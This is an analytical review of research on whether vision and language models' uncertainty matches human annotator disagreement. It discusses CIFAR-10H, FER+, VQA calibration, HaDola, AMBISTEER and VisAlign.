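If a model's uncertainty could show which clips divide people, there would be no need to recruit fifty more people for a clip. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, state the hypothesis this depends on, which is that models should be uncertain about the same items that annotators disagree on. Many systems already rely on something similar. Some answer only when a model is confident and pass everything else to a person. In active learning, researchers pay annotators to label the items a model is least sure about. Liang and colleagues go further with AniMINT, holding that a robust VLM *should* be unsure when an animation confuses people.

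### Measuring a model's uncertainty

There are four common ways to measure how sure a model is.

| Measure | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Read the probability of each answer and take the highest, or the entropy of all of them | Many commercial models don't provide them |
| Repeated answers | Ask the same question many times, group the replies by meaning, and see how much they vary | A model can repeat the same mistake every time |
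| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | The number may not match how often the model is right |
| Disagreement between models | Compare the answers of several models that are about equally accurate | Models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes |

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a vision-language model can seem more certain than it is when it repeats the same answer. One model answered "pouch" every time it was shown an ambiguous picture of a bag, but when the researchers altered the picture slightly, its answers varied between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". They recommend changing only the image, because when they also reworded the question, the answers varied more with the wording than with the picture. Their measure is meant to predict when a model's answer is wrong, rather than when people will disagree.

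The same distinction applies to calibration. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of an item that splits people 60 to 40. A model that chooses the majority label with 100 per cent confidence has no calibration error on that item, because the answer key contains the majority label. But its confidence does not reflect the disagreement of four people in ten.

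### Eight image classifiers

Singh and Pakrashi tested the hypothesis on two image datasets. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and ships, and about 51 people labelled each photograph. FER+ has 3,572 test photographs of faces, and up to ten people chose one of eight expressions for each face. The researchers trained eight image classifiers from three families on one label per image, then checked which images drew unanimous labels from the people and from the models.

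| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous, models unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People divided, models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, models divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People divided, models divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

On half the CIFAR-10H images, all eight models agreed with each other while people divided. That figure overstates the difference between models and people, because a single dissenter among 51 people counts as division. If every annotator made a random slip on 2 per cent of images, at least one of the 51 would dissent on about 64 per cent of images, which is also the share on which people divided. Random slips can't explain all the dissent, since it was concentrated in similar pairs such as deer and horse. But average disagreement was low, about what two dissenters in 51 would produce.

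The FER+ result is harder to explain by slips alone. At the same rate of slips, ten annotators would disagree on only 18 per cent of faces, but they disagreed on 72 per cent. Average disagreement was about the same as if two of the ten annotators had differed from the other eight.

Correlations use the amount of disagreement, so they avoid the problem of the lone dissenter. Singh and Pakrashi found that the correlation between one model's uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+. A value of 1 would mean that the model and people ranked the images in the same order. Annotators' random slips also lower these figures, since no model can predict them. Comparing two random halves of the annotators would show roughly how high a model could score, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

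Counting disagreements between the eight models gave correlations of 0.32 and 0.42, lower than the best single model on each dataset. Averaging the models' entropy gave 0.36 and 0.57, slightly better than any single model.

Singh and Pakrashi overstate their results when they conclude that agreement among models is uninformative about ambiguity. On CIFAR-10H, the models disagreed on 22 per cent of the images that people disagreed on and 7 per cent of the others. On FER+, the figures were 54 and 19 per cent. Models were about three times as likely to disagree where people did, which would help a researcher decide which images to send to more annotators. It still wouldn't be safe to let the models label the rest, because people also disagreed about many of the images on which the models were most confident. For FER+ faces with an average model confidence above 0.95, human disagreement was still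 nearly two-thirds of its overall level.

The models' confidence is a predictable result of their training. If 30 people see a deer and 21 see a horse, a training set with one label per image records only "deer", and training pushes the model towards full confidence in that answer. Singh and Pakrashi note that the match was better on FER+, where the training labels came from a vote among several people. But FER+ also has a different subject and fewer annotators per image, so the voting may not explain the better match.

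These classifiers are small, choose from a fixed list of labels and take no text, so the results say little about VLMs.

### Division without hesitation

Annotators can disagree even when none of them is unsure. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked five annotators to judge each of 225 statements twice, first against a caption and then against the photograph it described. The annotators said whether the caption or photograph supported the statement, contradicted it or left it open, explained their choice, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

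When annotators saw the photographs, their average confidence was 5.41 if all five agreed and 4.76 if they split three to two. Annotators on both sides of a split were usually fairly confident. Seeing the photograph didn't reliably reduce disagreement, which fell for 63 statements and rose for 85.

This weakens the hypothesis itself, which assumes that one model's hesitation should resemble disagreement among a whole group. A VLM that confidently gives one reading of a disputed photograph behaves much like a single annotator, but its answer is a poor guide to what the other annotators thought.

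Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open VLMs with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The median correlation between a model's entropy and human uncertainty was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs, and only about half the photograph correlations were statistically significant. Five annotators give a coarse measure of disagreement, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger. The study also doesn't cover the leading commercial models, which are much more capable.

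A model's uncertainty can match people's on average but poorly predict how uncertain they are about a particular image. *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?* (2026) found that a VLM, when asked repeatedly, answered "dwarf" more often for images in which more people saw a dwarf galaxy. But when the researchers grouped images by how often the VLM gave that answer, human votes varied widely within each group. An astronomer could use the model to estimate how people would vote over a large set of images, but not to choose which images need a second opinion.

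Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar pattern of answers either. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell if two people know each other. The best models were as accurate as the human crowd, but they favoured the answer "stranger", while human raters used the two answers about equally.

### Calibrating a model to accuracy or to people

Better calibration can make a model's answers less like people's. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested two older vision-language models, BEiT3 and LXMERT, on a later version of the VQA dataset, which also records ten answers to each question and how confident each annotator was. The study used the temperature setting to adjust each model's confidence.

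A temperature below 1 makes a model more confident, and a temperature above 1 makes it less confident. For BEiT3, a temperature of 0.6 brought confidence closest to accuracy and cut the calibration error from 0.094 to 0.039, but the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human answers rose from 1.70 to 3.23. LXMERT needed almost no adjustment, and its divergence fell slightly, from 1.89 to 1.77. A temperature of 2, chosen to match the human answers instead, lowered the divergence to 0.65 for BEiT3 and 0.73 for LXMERT.

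Under the VQA scoring rule, a model's confidence in an answer cannot always match both the score it will earn and the share of people who gave it. If four of the ten people say "blue" and the rest give other answers, "blue" still earns full marks, so a model calibrated to the score should be certain of it rather than give it the 40 per cent that would match people's answers.

The size of the effect is less trustworthy because of how Lan and colleagues defined the human distribution. They averaged the confidence of everyone who gave the same answer but ignored how many people gave it. Suppose eight people are sure that a shirt is green, one is sure it is yellow and one is sure it is blue. Each colour then gets a third of the distribution, although green had 80 per cent of the votes. A target this flat favours a high temperature. It may also explain why both models, oddly, seemed to match people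 best on the questions where people were least confident. Repeating the test with the share of annotators who gave each answer as the target would show how much of the effect remains.

### Choosing training data by human uncertainty

The same kind of confidence rating can help researchers decide what to train a model on. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, found that VLMs learned most from questions that annotators had answered confidently. Adding the questions with the least confident answers made the results worse. Their method, HaDola, therefore tries to leave such questions out:

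1. People label a random 5 per cent of the data and say how confident they are.
2. A model trained on those labels helps to identify which of the remaining questions would probably make people unsure, and the method discards them.
3. The current model labels the questions that are left.
4. Two checks remove labels that seem likely to harm training, and the model trains on the rest. The method then repeats the process with more questions.

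For three general-purpose VLMs, this gave better results than training on all the human labels, but for BEiT3 it didn't. Replacing the selection step with a random choice lowered the score of one of the VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL, from 76.8 to 72.2 on the VQA data.

The evidence that uncertain training questions do harm depends on a new score, which multiplies the usual VQA score by the annotators' confidence in the answer. On the usual score, the choice of training questions made only a marginal difference. The new score gives little credit for answers that annotators doubted, so a model's answers to uncertain questions are bound to look less valuable.

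HaDola also uses human uncertainty for a different purpose from AniMINT. Its training rewards a model for staying close to people's confidence on the questions HaDola keeps. But a designer would want the model to predict what confuses people, and a model that never trains on confusing questions has fewer chances to learn that.

### Asking a model how people will divide

Researchers can ask a model directly how much people disagree, instead of inferring it from the model's confidence. Ni and colleagues did this with language models of 8 to 671 billion parameters, on tasks covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. All the tasks used text, so the results may not apply to images.

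Each model either estimated what percentage of annotators would choose a label, or gave the most likely label ten times so that the answers could be counted. On items with strong disagreement, the direct estimate was closer to the human split in 98 per cent of comparisons. Repeated answers predicted the majority label better. The better method therefore depends on whether a researcher wants a distribution or a single label.

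Training a model to reason can make it worse at predicting how annotators will disagree. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the disputed items, the R1 models were closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Asking an ordinary chat model to think step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. In a sample of cases where two of the models gave different predictions, the R1 model usually made its prediction as if every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model took into account differences in people's backgrounds.

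None of the approaches worked very well. On every disputed item, the minority label had between a third and a half of the votes, so always estimating 50 per cent would never have been off by more than 17 percentage points. The models' estimates, averaged over model sizes, were off by 19 to 29 points, although the models had no information that the researchers had picked disputed items. Much smaller models trained on thousands of human label distributions did better than the best language model on four of the five disputed sets.

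### Getting a VLM to point out ambiguity

Some questions are ambiguous because several things in a picture fit them. If a photograph shows several men, someone asked what "the man" is holding might ask which man is meant or answer for each one. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three open VLMs with about 8 billion parameters would do the same.

By default, the models almost never asked for clarification. The researchers tried instructing them to ask, and also steering them, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations to push it towards a certain kind of reply. One model, Qwen3-VL, asked for clarification on 3 per cent of ambiguous questions with steering alone, 44 per cent with the instruction and 92 per cent with both.

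But the models then hedged on clear questions too. With the combination, they asked a clarifying question or gave a list of answers for 86 per cent of ambiguous questions and 66 per cent of clear ones, across all three models and two datasets. A prompt can therefore make a model express more doubt without making it better at telling when doubt is appropriate. Mushkani's instruction to answer "Not applicable" when evidence was unclear may have had a similar effect on the Montreal street scenes.

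AMBISTEER adds a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous, and steers the model away from hedging when the question seems clear. This reduced hedging on clear questions to 17 per cent, while the models still recognised 74 per cent of the ambiguous ones. The share of questions they handled appropriately rose from 59 to 77 per cent. In a check of 50 ambiguous questions per model, however, between 9 and 16 replies handled the ambiguity appropriately by covering several people or objects, but got facts about them wrong.

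The classifier used only Qwen3-VL's internal activations and was correct on 77 per cent of questions in one dataset and 94 per cent in the other. The activations therefore contained information about ambiguity that the model's replies rarely showed. Some of that information may concern the wording rather than the image, because the ambiguous questions in one dataset are clear questions with details removed. Even so, a confident reply doesn't prove that a model has failed to detect an ambiguity.

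### When a model sees better than people

A model that perceives an image better than people do should be more certain than they are, so a benchmark that penalises this certainty would be penalising better perception. Lee, Kim and colleagues responded to this objection in *VisAlign* (2023), a benchmark that includes deliberately uncertain images. Models must identify ten kinds of mammal, and 200 of the 900 test images are cropped, blurred, darkened or otherwise damaged to varying degrees. For each damaged image, 134 people named the animal or chose an option that meant "none of these, uncertain, or unrecognisable".

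If half or fewer of the annotators could name the animal, a model earns a point for abstaining, gets nothing for the correct name, and loses points for a wrong one. Lee and colleagues argue that heavy damage eventually removes every useful feature, so any prediction is then based on noise. They would first test whether a model behaves safely and test separately for superhuman perception, much as drugs are tested for toxicity before effectiveness.

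That reasoning is right for a completely black image, from which nobody can identify anything, but weaker for a dark image in which a model can reliably find an elephant. Giving no credit for the elephant may suit a safety test, but the result shouldn't count as evidence of poor perception. The abstention option also groups people who saw some other animal with people who couldn't see anything clearly, so the benchmark can't show which group a model is supposed to match.

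The image classifiers that Lee and colleagues tested gave very different answers from people on the damaged images. The distance between the two sets of answers was 0.54 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. On ordinary photographs, it was as low as 0.08.

How far the objection undermines the other results depends on what the labels record.

| Items | Could better perception justify more certainty than people have? |
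|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | Yes, because each shows one kind of object |
| FER+ faces | No, if the label records how viewers read the expression |
| VQA questions | For some, such as counting, but not where several answers are acceptable |
| Statements about photographs | Sometimes, if people overlooked a detail |
| Questions about "the man" in a picture of several men | No, because seeing every man clearly leaves the question ambiguous |

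The objection is therefore strongest against the 50.4 per cent figure for CIFAR-10H. All eight models agreed on 5,044 images that divided people, and most of the models were wrong on only 8 of them. But the correct answer was taken to be the annotators' majority vote, so this shows that the models agreed with most people, not that they saw more than people did. Better perception is unlikely to explain the models' confidence about the statements on photographs, because the best of the 13 VLMs matched the majority label on only 62 per cent of photographs, compared with 91 per cent for the best model on captions.

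VisAlign has the data for a fairer test, because its makers know which animal was in each picture before they damaged it. They could take the images that most people failed to identify and report how often a model's confident answers were correct. If a model was right 95 per cent of the time when it was 95 per cent confident, its confidence would be justified, however many people had answered "unrecognisable".
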